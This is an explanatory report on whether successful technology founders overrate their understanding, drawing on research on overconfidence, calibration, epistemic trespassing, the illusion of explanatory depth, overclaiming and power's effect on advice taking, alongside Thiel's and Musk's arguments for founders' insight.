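# Do successful technology founders overestimate how well they understand the world?

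## What it means to overestimate one's understanding

Critics of famous technology founders often say that they tend to overestimate how well they understand the world. These critics argue that someone who has built a great company starts to feel qualified in economics, medicine or war. Admirers reply that these founders got rich by seeing something everyone else had missed, so some certainty is to be expected. The two sides disagree partly about psychology and partly about how much success in business can prove.

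When founders overestimate their understanding, it matters outside business because some of them now control very large fortunes. On 1 December 2026 the six richest people in the world were all technology founders, according to the Forbes ranking reported in InternetUA's *Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026). Elon Musk, whose companies include SpaceX and Tesla, came first with $890 billion, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon second with $377 billion. Those six and Larry Ellison of Oracle, who was tenth, held about $2.3 trillion of the top ten's $2.8 trillion. These fortunes fluctuate considerably: Burleigh (2026), in *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again*, put Musk above $1 trillion in October. Some of the money goes into politics. Fortune reported the same week that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had spent $102 million fighting a proposed California tax on billionaires.

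Founders also advise governments. In March 2026 President Trump named the first 13 members of his council on science and technology. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) lists Brin, Ellison, Michael Dell, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among them. R&D World's *How one corner of Silicon Valley captured Trump's science and tech council* counts seven chief executives or co-founders of technology companies among the 13, though two of them, Safra Catz and Lisa Su, are known for running companies that other people founded. Only one of the 13 was a university scientist, which the American Institute of Physics described as an apparent break with earlier administrations.

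A founder's product can also move political opinion. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned American users of Musk's social network X to a feed sorted by the platform's algorithm or one sorted by time. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Over seven weeks, people who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions, but switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. The experiment cannot show whether anyone at X intended this.

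### Who counts, and how few there are

A successful technology founder, in what follows, is someone who started a technology company that went public, was sold at a profit to its investors, or grew very large. Very few people who start companies get that far. Catalini, Guzman and Stern (2019), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, studied nearly all businesses registered in the United States between 1995 and 2005, and put the share that reach a stock-market listing or a successful sale at less than one in 2,000. (A companion paper by Catalini and colleagues says one in 1,000. Either way it's tiny.)

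That counts every sort of business, most of which were never meant to grow. Founders who raise venture capital, which professionals invest in young companies on other people's behalf in exchange for shares, are a more ambitious group. Even so, *Dilution vs. Risk Taking* (Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues, 2025) finds that 84% of founders in American venture deals get nothing from their stake, while the top 2% take most of the money. *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (Hall and Woodward, 2010) used older data and put the share who get nothing at almost three-quarters. These figures leave out many successful founders, since about 85% of the companies that reached a listing or a good sale in the data of Catalini and colleagues did so without venture capital.

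Figures like these are base rates, meaning how often something happens across all similar cases. A base rate is a sensible place to start a forecast before adjusting for whatever is special about the case. Julia Galef, who writes about reasoning, gives an example in Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Scout and Soldier Mindsets* (2021). When Bezos was deciding whether to start Amazon, he guessed that about 10% of internet start-ups succeed, then raised the estimate of his own chance to about 30% because he judged that he was smart and had a good idea. This makes the 20-point adjustment explicit, so others can dispute it.

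It is hard to decide which cases are similar. A founder with venture money could start from one in 2,000, the rate for all new firms, or from 16%, the share of venture-backed founders who got anything at all. These rates differ by a factor of more than 300 and measure different kinds of success. So before calling a founder's estimate inflated, it helps to ask what the estimate should have been.

### Three different mistakes

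In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy reviewed the research and found that psychologists had for decades used the word "overconfidence" for three different errors.

Overestimation is thinking that one's performance or chance of success is better than it is. A student who thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three has overestimated. So has a founder who says "we will have a million users by Christmas" and means it, when sign-ups are on track for 200,000. A founder who says "our goal is a million users by Christmas" is stating an aim, and can say it honestly while expecting to fall well short. Anyone using founders' boasts as evidence has to separate predictions from goals, though Spencer Greenberg, who hosts Clearer Thinking, observes that listeners barely notice the difference between "we're going to be the best" and "our goal is to be the best".

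Overplacement is thinking that one ranks higher among others than one does. "I understand this market better than anyone" is overplacement if three competitors understand it just as well. The same sentence, word for word, is simply accurate if the speaker has spent ten years in a market that nobody else bothered to study. Moore and Healy therefore subtract the real gap from the believed one:

$$\text{overplacement} = (E[X_i] - E[X_j]) - (x_i - x_j)$$

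Here $E[X_i]$ is the score a person expects for themselves, $E[X_j]$ is the score they expect for someone else, and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two actual scores. A founder who expects to beat a rival by three points but wins by two has overplaced by one point, despite scoring higher than the rival.

Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. It is clearest when people give ranges that are too narrow. A founder is overprecise, for example, if they say "I'm 90% sure that sales next year will be between $48 million and $52 million" when ranges that narrow have contained the right answer only half the time in the past. "We run out of cash in the last week of March" is just as exact, but the exactness is justified because the founder can work out the date from the bank balance and the payroll. Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own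 Knowledge, Despite Errors*, a summary of later work by Moore and Albert Mannes, connects overprecision with investors who overvalue their holdings, doctors who settle on a diagnosis too early, and intolerance of dissent. Intolerance of dissent is a particular worry in a person whom few employees dare to contradict.

Moore and Healy tested whether people with one of the three kinds of overconfidence also have the other two. They gave 82 participants at Carnegie Mellon University 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. After each quiz, before seeing the answers, participants estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant.

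On the hard quizzes, people overestimated their scores, getting 0.71 questions right on average but thinking they had got 1.50. But they thought the other person had done better than they had, and after correction for real differences, they placed themselves 1.36 points too low. Both errors reversed on the easy quizzes, where people scored 8.86, guessed 8.64, and placed themselves 0.48 points too high. Overprecision appeared throughout, as ranges people were 90.5% confident in contained the true score 73.1% of the time.

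People can misjudge how they compare with others without being vain, because they have a rough idea of how they did and a worse idea of how everybody else did. Before a quiz, participants expected scores of about five out of ten. After a hard quiz, they lowered their estimate of their own score most of the way to the truth, but they had less information about the other person's score, so that estimate stayed closer to five. They therefore overestimated how well the other person had done, and after an easy quiz they underestimated it for the same reason.

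Trivia quizzes differ greatly from running a company, so their numbers shouldn't be relied on here. But a founder could, in principle, overestimate and underplace at once, by giving their own start-up a 20% chance of success when 5% would be right, while giving a competitor 30%. Another might be certain of selling exactly 10,000 units and then sell 40,000, which combines overprecision with *under*estimation. Evidence of one error therefore can't be used as evidence of another. Collins, in *Overconfidence*, gives a good example of writers forgetting this when they explain a chief executive's disastrous merger by noting that most drivers think they are better than average. The drivers are overplacing themselves, whereas the executive, if overconfident at all, overestimated what the merger would achieve.

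### Keeping score

The standard way to check someone's confidence is to measure calibration, which is how closely their stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a founder makes 20 forecasts with 70% confidence in each, about 14 should come true. If only 8 do, the founder is probably overconfident, because a well-calibrated forecaster would get 8 or fewer right in only about one in 200 such sets. Getting 11 right would be much weaker evidence, because a well-calibrated forecaster would get 11 or fewer right in about one in nine sets.

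This arithmetic assumes that the forecasts are independent, and founders' forecasts often aren't. If twenty forecasts about one company all fail because one large customer left, they should count as closer to one miss than to twenty.

A single forecast is even weaker evidence of how well someone judges their chances. Bezos gave Amazon a 30% chance of success, and the fact that it succeeded doesn't make his estimate wrong, since things with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. Galef says much the same on Clearer Thinking, arguing that Amazon is only one case and so gives little reason to call Bezos underconfident.

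Good calibration is also different from knowing a lot. If 10% of internet start-ups succeed, someone who gives every one of them a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which ones will succeed. It takes real insight to give some companies a 60% chance and others 1%, and still be well calibrated.

### "We will ship by June"

In one meeting, a founder might say "we will ship by June", "people will want this product" and "this is how inflation works" in the same tone of voice, although these are quite different kinds of claims.

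A founder's prediction that a product will ship by June is partly a promise. If the schedule slips in April, the founder can cut features, hire contractors or ask everyone to work weekends. This report uses "execution confidence" for the belief that one can bring about a result that depends partly on one's own effort. Such confidence can be too high, and plenty of products miss their ship dates, but the founder has some power to make the prediction come true.

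The claim about inflation, by contrast, expresses confidence in general understanding, the belief that one grasps how some part of the world works. Hard work might improve the founder's theory of inflation, but it doesn't change the facts that make the theory right or wrong.

Whether a founder is right that people will want a product depends partly on things the founder can change, such as the price, the design, the sales pitch and which customers to pursue. It also depends on whether enough people have the problem the product solves, which the founder doesn't control. When the product sells, it's hard to tell afterwards how much each of these contributed. One founder may have understood the customers from the beginning, while another may have guessed badly and fixed the product a dozen times until somebody bought it. They can end up with similar companies and fortunes, but only the first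 has much reason to trust their original picture of what people want.

A rough test of what a founder's claim was about is to ask what the founder should do on learning that things aren't going as claimed. The claim was mostly about execution if the founder should work differently, and mostly about understanding if the founder should change their mind.

There is some reason to expect the two beliefs to go wrong in different ways. Moore and Healy cite reviews showing that people are more inclined to think they will do better than others when they control the outcome than when chance decides it. By their theory, this tendency should reverse on hard tasks, so it doesn't always hold. But it does mean that being too optimistic about shipping dates doesn't show that a founder is too sure about inflation.

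Money and power also let people bring about some things that others can only predict. Nearly everyone who says "the public will come round to my view" is making a prediction about other people, but the owner of a social network whose feed shifts political opinion is partly describing a plan. That power has no effect on whether the view is correct.

### Sounding sure and being sure

Galef draws another distinction that is easy to confuse with the last one. In an article published by NBC Bay Area, she separates epistemic confidence, which is how certain someone is that something is true, from social confidence, which is how self-assured they seem. People show social confidence by speaking up, looking relaxed and acting as though they deserve to be in the room. They can have it alongside execution confidence or confidence in their general understanding, or when both are low.

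Bezos is Galef's main example again. While raising Amazon's first money, he told investors they had about a 70% chance of losing it. Astral Codex Ten also recounts this in a review of Galef's book. The investors whose reasons Galef could find talked about his passion, energy and preparation. John Doerr of the venture firm Kleiner Perkins recalled a man with a boisterous laugh bounding down the steps. Galef takes such cases to show that founders don't need false beliefs to succeed. However, investors who backed a charming founder with bad odds and lost everything are less likely to appear in such anecdotes.

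Galef cites a 2012 laboratory study in which researchers filmed university students working in small groups and asked other people to rate how capable each student seemed. Raters judged students more capable if they talked more and looked more relaxed. How certain the students said they were of their estimates hardly affected the ratings.

If observers respond to a founder's manner in this way, their opinion of how certain the founder is isn't worth much. In a much-repeated quote, someone Galef thinks was an early colleague says that Musk cannot conceive of failing. But Musk has said he gave Tesla and SpaceX each about a 10% chance of success, as Galef notes in Noahpinion's *Julia Galef*. His recollection may be flattering too. But a number that someone wrote down in advance, or a bet they placed with their own money, is far better evidence of what they believed than the impression they made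 on stage. This also applies to quiet founders, who can be wildly overprecise too.

### What the disagreement is about

There are three serious views of founders' confidence. The first is that success makes founders overestimate what they know, because they take a win that owed much to luck and effort as proof of general understanding. The second is that founders see important truths that most informed people miss, and often seem overconfident only because they are right early. The third is that overconfidence is useful even when the beliefs behind it are false, because it leads people to start companies and keep going when a sober estimate would have stopped them.

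The first and last could both be true of the same person. The first two conflict more, mostly over questions of fact. One is how often founders' forecasts come true compared with how confident the founders were. Another is how much a single enormous success reveals about judgment when thousands of people were trying and somebody was likely to succeed. A third is whether any unusual judgment founders have holds up in fields where they have no company and no customers to correct them. The claim that overconfidence is beneficial depends on what overconfident founders later do with money and companies, and on who bears the loss when they are wrong.

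## The case that success leads founders to overrate what they know

The argument that success inflates founders' sense of what they know goes roughly like this:

1. Success in one field makes people feel more competent in general.
2. Wealth and status drive away the people who would otherwise correct them.
3. Most large questions, such as how a country should respond to a pandemic, need knowledge from several fields.
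4. So successful founders will often be surer of their opinions than their knowledge allows.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Founders learn while they build companies, so their knowledge may have grown along with their confidence, and one who started out too timid might end up about as confident as they should be. The argument holds only if confidence grows faster than knowledge. That seems plausible for questions far from the founder's business, since ten years of selling payroll software teaches a person almost nothing about viruses, but the evidence for it is patchy.

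### Judging outside one's field

In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates questions Athenians known for their skill and finds that each thinks himself wise about other important matters because he has succeeded at his craft. The philosopher Ballantyne (2018) retells the story in *Epistemic Trespassing*, his name for the error.

Epistemic trespassing is when experts in one field pass judgment in another where they lack competence. Ballantyne treats a field as a set of questions, and an expert as someone with enough relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it. A trespasser can lack either the evidence or the skill. A founder who is good with statistics may not know which drug trials exist, while another may have read every trial without noticing that half of them were too small to show anything.

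Linus Pauling is the standard example of success leading someone to overrate what they know. He won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for campaigning against atomic weapons. He later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When studies found no such effects, Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science. Vitamin C manufacturers funded his campaign and profited from it.

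Pauling's story shows that a first-rate scientist can go badly wrong outside his own field, but it is little evidence of how often this happens. Ballantyne chose him because he was wrong, and a scientist who was right outside his field would not have served well as a warning. Pauling himself won his other Nobel Prize for work well beyond chemistry.

Ballantyne objects to people holding confident opinions on questions outside their field, but not to their looking into those questions. On this view, a founder could spend a month reading epidemiology and asking epidemiologists questions without doing anything wrong, but would overstep by announcing that the epidemiologists had misread their own data.

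Large questions make it hard to avoid trespassing on other people's fields, because many of them belong to several fields at once. Researchers need palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography to work out what caused the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Ballantyne calls such questions "hybridized". Whether to close schools during an epidemic is also a hybridized question, because the answer depends on how the virus spreads, what children lose by staying at home, and how long parents will put up with it. Hardly anyone is an expert on all of these subjects, and Ballantyne concludes that trespassing is common among ordinary academics as well as celebrities.

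If nearly everyone who answers a big question is trespassing outside their expertise, founders aren't unusual for doing so. Their critics have to show that founders do it with less hesitation, or with fewer people checking their work.

### What trespassers say in their defence

Ballantyne considers three things a trespasser might say. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. This is sometimes right, and nobody needs to study astrology before dismissing it. But outsiders are badly placed to tell a worthless field from one they haven't understood. To be sure, they would have to learn so much about the field that they would hardly be outsiders anymore.

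A trespasser might instead claim to have evidence that settles the question. Ballantyne asks why, then, the specialists are still arguing. A founder could answer that the specialists are all making the same mistake. That does happen, but the founder would need to explain why so many informed people missed it.

Ballantyne expects the most common defence to be that skills carry over, so that anyone who can think clearly about engineering can think clearly about economics. Psychologists call this transfer and have studied it for more than a century. In a 1941 experiment, boys fired BB guns at an underwater target. Some had first learned how water bends light, and when the experimenters changed the target's depth, those boys needed fewer shots than the others to hit it. So what people learn in one task can help them in a very similar one.

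Skills transfer less well to less similar tasks. Children in Brazil who could do sums while selling corn and peanuts in the street couldn't solve similar problems on paper at school. In another experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve the same puzzle when it was about warfare. People also apply familiar methods where they make no sense. When researchers told middle-school students that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters of them gave a number. One boy added the animals to get 36 and said the problem was easy. A founder who rescued a company by cutting staff and shipping faster could make a similar mistake by trying the same methods on a government department whose problems have nothing to do with staff numbers or speed.

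Most of these studies used schoolchildren or puzzles, but one that tested professionals had results more favourable to outsiders. In it, historians and high-school students tried to make sense of conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington. Historians who specialised in America did best, but historians of other places and periods still beat the students. By analogy, a founder might understand an unfamiliar industry better than most people do but worse than the people who work in it. That founder would be overconfident if they thought they understood the industry better than the people who work in it.

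Ballantyne advises looking at track records. If a classically trained pianist claims to be able to play jazz like Oscar Peterson, it makes sense to ask them to play some. Founders who have tried working in other fields have track records there too, though a single success or failure proves little.

Ballantyne uses the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people who know little about a subject also tend not to realise how little they know, to explain why trespassers so rarely notice what they are doing. This support is weaker than it looks because, as *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* points out, some of the effect is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Researchers dispute how much of the effect this explains. The people with the lowest scores on a test include some who were unlucky that day. These unlucky people look overconfident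 when they rate themselves closer to average, even if they have judged their usual ability correctly.

In the opinion piece *Technological trespassers*, Bowles, a designer, applies this argument to the technology industry. He thinks trespassing is rampant there and attributes some of it to a habit of working out every interesting problem from first principles, when a few months of reading or a good mentor would be quicker. He isn't much worried by people who dabble in a neighbouring technical field, since many of them got into the industry that way. He worries much more about uninformed opinions on vaccines or voting rights. The essay has no data, so it is one insider's impression, but the habit it describes would fit the argument about founders well.

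### When crossing fields is reasonable

A competing view in philosophy is that people are entitled to judge questions outside their own field far more often than Ballantyne allows. Fields overlap, so competence in one usually brings some competence in related ones. An estate agent who has seen hundreds of house sales may well spot a mistake in a mortgage document, and the lender should take it seriously.

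Medicine has more serious examples. The blood specialist in charge of a patient's care might overrule a cancer specialist who recommends a bone-marrow transplant, because the patient can't absorb enough nutrition to survive it. The blood specialist knows less about cancer but more about the patient as a whole, and the decision depends on both kinds of knowledge.

Outsiders can also solve problems that have defeated specialists. InnoCentive, a company started by the drug maker Eli Lilly, posted 21 problems online that had stumped Lilly's chemists, and outsiders solved just over a third of them. One solver was a lawyer who worked on chemical patents.

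On this view, people have less authority on a subject the further it is from their own field. The founder of a chip company has probably learned a lot about electricity supply, because chips and the buildings that house them use so much electricity, but has no such head start on cancer. Founders may even come into contact with more fields than most specialists do, since anyone who runs a company has to deal with lawyers, lenders, regulators and unhappy employees. But they often know those fields only as customers.

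The two views lead to similar advice. Ballantyne thinks an outsider's opinion becomes much more reasonable once a colleague from the other field has tested it, and calls this arrangement an "easement", after the legal right to cross someone else's land. At InnoCentive, too, people who knew the subject reviewed what outsiders sent in. A rich founder can quickly hire a specialist in almost any field, but the specialist may not feel free to say that the founder's idea is bad, and the founder may not listen.

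### Thinking one understands how things work

Psychologists have found that ordinary people overestimate their understanding of ordinary objects. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the best-known experiments in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants first learned what shallow, partial and deep understanding look like on a seven-point scale. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that only someone who understood the mechanism could get right, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

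Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding of mechanisms lower after trying to explain them, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Keil wrote in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010) that people asked to explain a lock, a flush toilet or a bicycle may come up with only one or two correct components.

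Wilson notes in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* that regression to the mean could produce some of the fall in self-ratings, because people who rate themselves very highly by mistake will tend to choose a lower number the second time. Later experiments with a control group suggest that it does produce some of it. People who copied out a passage between the two ratings also lowered their scores, but by less than people who had tried to explain something.

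One reason for the illusion is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, asked 329 students to rate their understanding of 41 devices. Half of them saw each device whole, and the other half saw it with its parts exposed, for example a car with the bonnet up. The students who saw whole devices gave themselves an average of 5.37 out of seven, against 4.22 for those who saw the parts. The gap appeared for 40 of the 41 devices. (The spray bottle was the exception.)

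Founders have many chances to make this mistake on a larger scale. A founder who has borrowed money at 2% and again at 8% knows what interest rates do to a company. They may then feel that they understand how a central bank should set rates, but that is a question about how rates work, which they have never had to answer.

People can easily talk about a policy without testing their sense that they understand it. Zemla and Corral describe an earlier study in which participants rated their understanding of political policies, then either gave reasons for a policy or explained how it would work. Participants who explained how it would work lowered their ratings, but those who gave reasons did not. Interviewers generally ask founders why they favour a tariff or a tax cut. Asking them to explain, step by step, how it would work would better test their understanding.

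People also confuse what they know with what others know. Wilson reports a set of experiments in which participants read about made-up phenomena. Participants rated their own understanding higher when they learned that scientists understood the phenomenon and that they could easily look it up themselves. A founder who employs 200 engineers has far better access to other people's knowledge than those participants had, and might find it even harder to distinguish their own understanding from the engineers'.

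Relying on other people's understanding isn't bad in itself, and Keil argues that scientists do it too. Most researchers who use brain scanners understand only a little about how the machine's signals become the final results, and trust the physicists who do understand it. Science works because scientists are good at judging whom to trust and when to defer. So a founder can understand almost everything only roughly and still make good decisions, if they know whom to believe. Losing honest advisers would therefore hurt founders more than shallow knowledge alone.

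### Does the feeling spread from one subject to another?

The argument about founders depends on success in one field raising people's sense of what they know in others. Some experiments have found that a drop in this sense can spread from one topic to others. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, ran three experiments with 240, 327 and 264 people. Participants rated their understanding of six things, tried to explain one, and then rated all six again. After struggling to explain a zipper, for instance, people reported knowing less about how snow forms. Wilson also found this spread in an experiment with a different design, where ratings fell further for the devices people hadn't explained than for the ones they had.

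People therefore seem to judge their knowledge of any one subject partly by how knowledgeable they feel in general. Success might raise that general feeling, just as failure seems to lower it. But this is a guess, because these experiments only tested what happens when people discover that they know less than they thought.

*When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015) studied "overclaiming", which means claiming to know things that don't exist. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people to rate their general knowledge of personal finance and then their familiarity with 15 financial terms, including three invented ones such as "pre-rated stocks". People who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to say they had heard of the invented terms, regardless of how much they really knew.

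They don't seem to have been bluffing. The Association for Psychological Science's *Impossible Knowledge* reports that the effect was no smaller when the researchers warned people that some of the terms were bogus.

The researchers also used geography quizzes to test whether feeling expert causes people to claim knowledge they don't have. Some participants took an easy quiz, which made them feel more expert, and others took a hard one. *Overclaiming* (Bownds, 2015) reports that those who took the easy quiz were more inclined to say they knew places that don't exist. Taking the easy quiz is about as close as a laboratory gets to the experience of a founder whose first company took off in an easy market.

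But people overclaimed within the subjects they felt they knew. Those who thought they knew a lot about biology, for example, were more likely to claim impossible knowledge about biology in particular. This suggests that a software founder would be prone to overclaim about software, but would overclaim about epidemiology only after coming to feel knowledgeable about that too. The experiments don't show that success in business produces that feeling.

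In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) found that people with real expertise in a subject were less likely to claim knowledge of it that they didn't have, while people who only believed they were experts were more likely to.

Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil found in *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) that well-educated people judged their grasp of familiar general topics fairly accurately, but overrated how well they could explain topics from the subject they had studied at college. They hadn't noticed how much detail they had forgotten. A founder who wrote the company's first product in 2008 and hasn't touched the code in a decade could make the same mistake. The finding also counts slightly against the charge that founders go wrong by straying outside their field, since these participants overrated themselves in their own subject.

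### Feeling expert and taking advice

Chicago Booth Review's *Think You’re an Expert?* describes five studies by Samuel Borislow and Daniel Bartels, published in March 2026, on how feeling like an expert affects people's choices of products such as cars, wine and laundry detergent. In one study, 390 people recruited online rated their knowledge of the products and then took quizzes on them. Their ratings were only moderately related to their quiz scores.

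In another study, 335 people chose between two cars or two wines, and could pick two extra features to compare. Some features, such as a wine's price, region or grape, were easy to compare directly. Others, such as tasting notes, took more knowledge to interpret. People who actually knew the product made more use of the features that were hard to compare, while those who felt knowledgeable favoured the easy ones. In other studies in the set, people who felt expert were also less likely to take advice or look for more information before choosing.

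If founders behave the same way, one who feels expert about hospitals might compare them on cost per patient and waiting times, and miss what a nurse would have noticed on the ward. But choosing a wine has very low stakes, so people may sensibly skip the research. The results are also correlational, so they don't establish that feeling expert causes people to stop asking.

Power seems to have a similar effect on advice. Researchers often measure how much people use advice by asking for an estimate, showing them somebody else's, and letting them revise. The weight a person puts on the advice is then

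$$w = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A founder who guesses that a market has 100,000 customers, hears 200,000 from an adviser and settles on 120,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.2. If the two are equally good at such guesses, and their errors are independent and don't lean high or low, the best weight is 0.5, which would shrink the founder's typical error by about 29%. A weight of 0.2 would shrink it by only 18%. Under the same assumptions about errors, however, 0.2 is the best weight if the founder's typical error is half the size of the adviser's. People who know much more than their advisers should mostly ignore them, so a founder who rarely takes advice is making a mistake only if the advisers are better than the founder thinks.

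Kelly See and colleagues tested the effects of power in four studies, reported in *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (2011). In one, professionals rated their own power at work while their colleagues rated how readily they took advice. Two others were experiments that varied how powerful people felt. People with more power took less advice, and greater confidence in their own judgment helped explain why. In the last experiment, the more powerful participants' final answers were also less accurate, so better knowledge doesn't explain why they took less advice.

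Nathanael Fast and colleagues ran five experiments for *Power and Overconfident Decision-Making* (2012). Some participants recalled a time when they had held power over others, and in one experiment the researchers assigned people to high-power or low-power roles. Those who felt powerful made overconfident decisions that cost them money. The effect disappeared when the researchers made powerful people feel incompetent in the area where they held power. Founders of large companies presumably feel incompetent in this way less often than most people do.

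These experiments suggest that powerful people listen less, but they don't address the other half of the claim about correction, that the people around them stop speaking up. Founders still face some correction that money can't easily remove, because customers stop buying bad products and competitors take advantage of bad decisions. A founder who is wrong about inflation faces no comparable consequence. So if success makes founders overconfident, they should be more overconfident about public questions than about their own business.

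### None of these people were founders

The participants in all these experiments were students, online volunteers and ordinary professionals rather than successful technology founders, so applying the results to founders takes several assumptions.

The safest claim is that founders have the same weaknesses as everyone else. The illusion of explanatory depth appears in both novices and experts, and it would be odd if founders were immune. But a shared weakness doesn't make founders worse than other people, so the argument also has to show that success adds to it.

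Making a fortune may not affect a person in the same way as taking an easy geography quiz or spending a few minutes remembering a time they had power. Years of being right about important things, in front of thousands of employees, could have a far stronger effect. Those years could also teach founders their limits, since most have seen many of their own ideas fail. The experiments are too short to tell which is more common. Founders who credit a success to good timing rather than skill also have less reason to feel wise afterwards.

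The least supported assumption is that feeling competent in one field makes people feel knowledgeable in distant ones. The results on overclaiming are evidence against it. The best evidence for it is the spread of doubt that Meyers and colleagues found, but that was a loss of confidence rather than a gain.

Even if successful founders are unusually sure of themselves on every subject, success might not be the cause, because very confident people may be more likely to start companies. To find out, researchers would have to test the same founders on questions outside their business before and after they got rich, and compare them with founders whose companies failed. If success makes founders overconfident, the gap between their confidence and their accuracy should widen over the years in those who succeeded but not in those who failed.

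## The case that successful founders see what others miss

Founders' admirers would say that founders were just as sure of themselves before anyone had heard of them, and that success only proved them right.

### Secrets

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the software company Palantir and was the first outside investor in Facebook, has made this case at the greatest length. Thiel and Masters's *Zero to One* (2014) starts from a question Thiel likes to ask in job interviews: "What important truth do very few people agree with you on?" He thinks "our educational system is broken" is a bad answer because plenty of people already agree, and that a good answer is a truth that is the opposite of what most people believe. His own answer is that most people expect globalization to define the future, but new technology will matter more.

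Thiel asks founders which valuable company nobody is building. He calls every correct answer a secret, which he defines as "something important and unknown, something hard to do but doable" (quoted in Danco, 2015).

The book grew out of a course Thiel taught at Stanford in 2012, and Masters's notes from it give more examples. Some secrets are about nature, and others are things that people would rather not discuss. Banks were losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year to fraud and kept quiet about it, so PayPal learned how common fraud was only by experiencing it. Tesla's secret, according to Thiel, was that people invested in clean energy largely because it was fashionable. Tesla embraced the fashion and sold electric sports cars to the rich, which seemed crazy in 2005, when making better solar panels seemed more sensible.

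Thiel thinks most people have given up looking for secrets because schools reward small steps, people are afraid of being wrong, and claiming to see what others don't seems arrogant. According to Stanford Law School, he told students that anyone who thinks there are no secrets left won't find any. That is probably true, and it is a reason to look for secrets, but it doesn't show that someone who looks has found one.

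A secret is true by definition, so saying that great companies rest on secrets leaves out the companies whose founders mistook a false belief for a secret. According to Masters, Thiel himself told the class there was a good chance that any given secret was wrong. He also made fun of physicists who think they know everything because they know fundamental things. One physics PhD interrupted his PayPal interviewer to shout that he already knew the question. He was wrong, and PayPal didn't hire him.

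Yet in the same lecture Thiel offered opinions on nutrition, cancer research, the structure of government and the American trade deficit. He thought the deficit, then about 4% of GDP, was probably unsustainable, and concluded that farming technology might be a good investment. He didn't say when the deficit would have to shrink, so it's hard to judge whether he was right.

### Reasoning from first principles

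Elon Musk recommends looking for such truths by reasoning from first principles, which means finding the most basic truths about a subject and working up from there. In a 2013 interview with Levine, *Entrepreneur Elon Musk Talks About his Background in Physics*, he contrasted this with reasoning by analogy, which he described as copying other people with minor variations. Someone reasoning by analogy would assume that rockets will always be expensive because they always have been. Musk instead asked what a rocket is made of and what those materials cost, and found that they came to a few percent of the rocket's price. He concluded that people were "being pretty silly" and that a clever company could build a much cheaper rocket.

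He reasoned about batteries in the same way. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk Lifted A Problem-Solving Skill From Aristotle* (2019) recounts Musk's complaint about people who said battery packs would always cost about $600 per kilowatt-hour. He put the cost of the metals and other ingredients at about $80. The average pack price fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, according to McKerracher of the research firm BloombergNEF. Packs for stationary storage, such as those that back up a power grid, were down to $70, according to ESS News' *Lithium-ion battery pack prices fall to $108/kWh*.

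So Musk was right about the direction, but $70 is less than his figure for the ingredients alone. That figure had seemed the solid part of his calculation, but it assumed batteries would need cobalt and nickel, and it proved too high partly because manufacturers moved to a chemistry that uses neither.

A calculation like this shows that the cost of materials doesn't rule out a low price, but not that anyone will achieve one. The raw materials in a computer chip also cost little compared with the chip, but the difference goes to necessary spending on design and very expensive factories. SpaceX did go on to build cheaper rockets, but Musk had to try before he knew whether the other costs were avoidable.

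The method also requires a fairly complete list of parts, which exists for a battery but not for inflation. Musk told Levine that nobody can reason this way all the time because it takes too much mental energy. He saves it for pressing technical problems and business emergencies, and thinks people have to rely on analogy for most of life. By his account, a founder's opinion on a subject they have thought about only briefly probably comes from somebody else.

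### What profit proves

One economic argument for trusting founders doesn't depend on how they reason. If everyone can see that an idea is good, many people will pursue it, and competition will eliminate the profit. A founder who makes a lot of money must therefore have been right about something that other people got wrong.

Suppose a company will be worth $V$ if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Investors think its chance of success is $q$, so they price it at $qV$. If the true chance is $p$, someone who buys the company at that price makes an average profit of

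$$pV - qV = (p - q)V$$

If a company will end up worth either $1 billion or nothing, and investors give it a 2% chance of success, it costs $20 million to buy. If the true chance is 6%, the buyer gains $40 million on average, despite losing everything 94 times in 100.

The founder's own estimate doesn't appear in the formula, so a founder who thinks the chance of success is 30% makes the same average profit as one who correctly thinks it is 6%. The first founder has seen something that investors missed, but also overestimates the chance of success fivefold.

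The argument has a gap, though, because founders can also profit by doing an obvious thing better than their competitors. Such founders were right about their ability to carry out the plan, but may have had no unusual beliefs about the world.

Founders have two other advantages inside their companies. Their mistakes soon cost them money, and they learn things by building that outsiders can't easily look up, as PayPal did about fraud.

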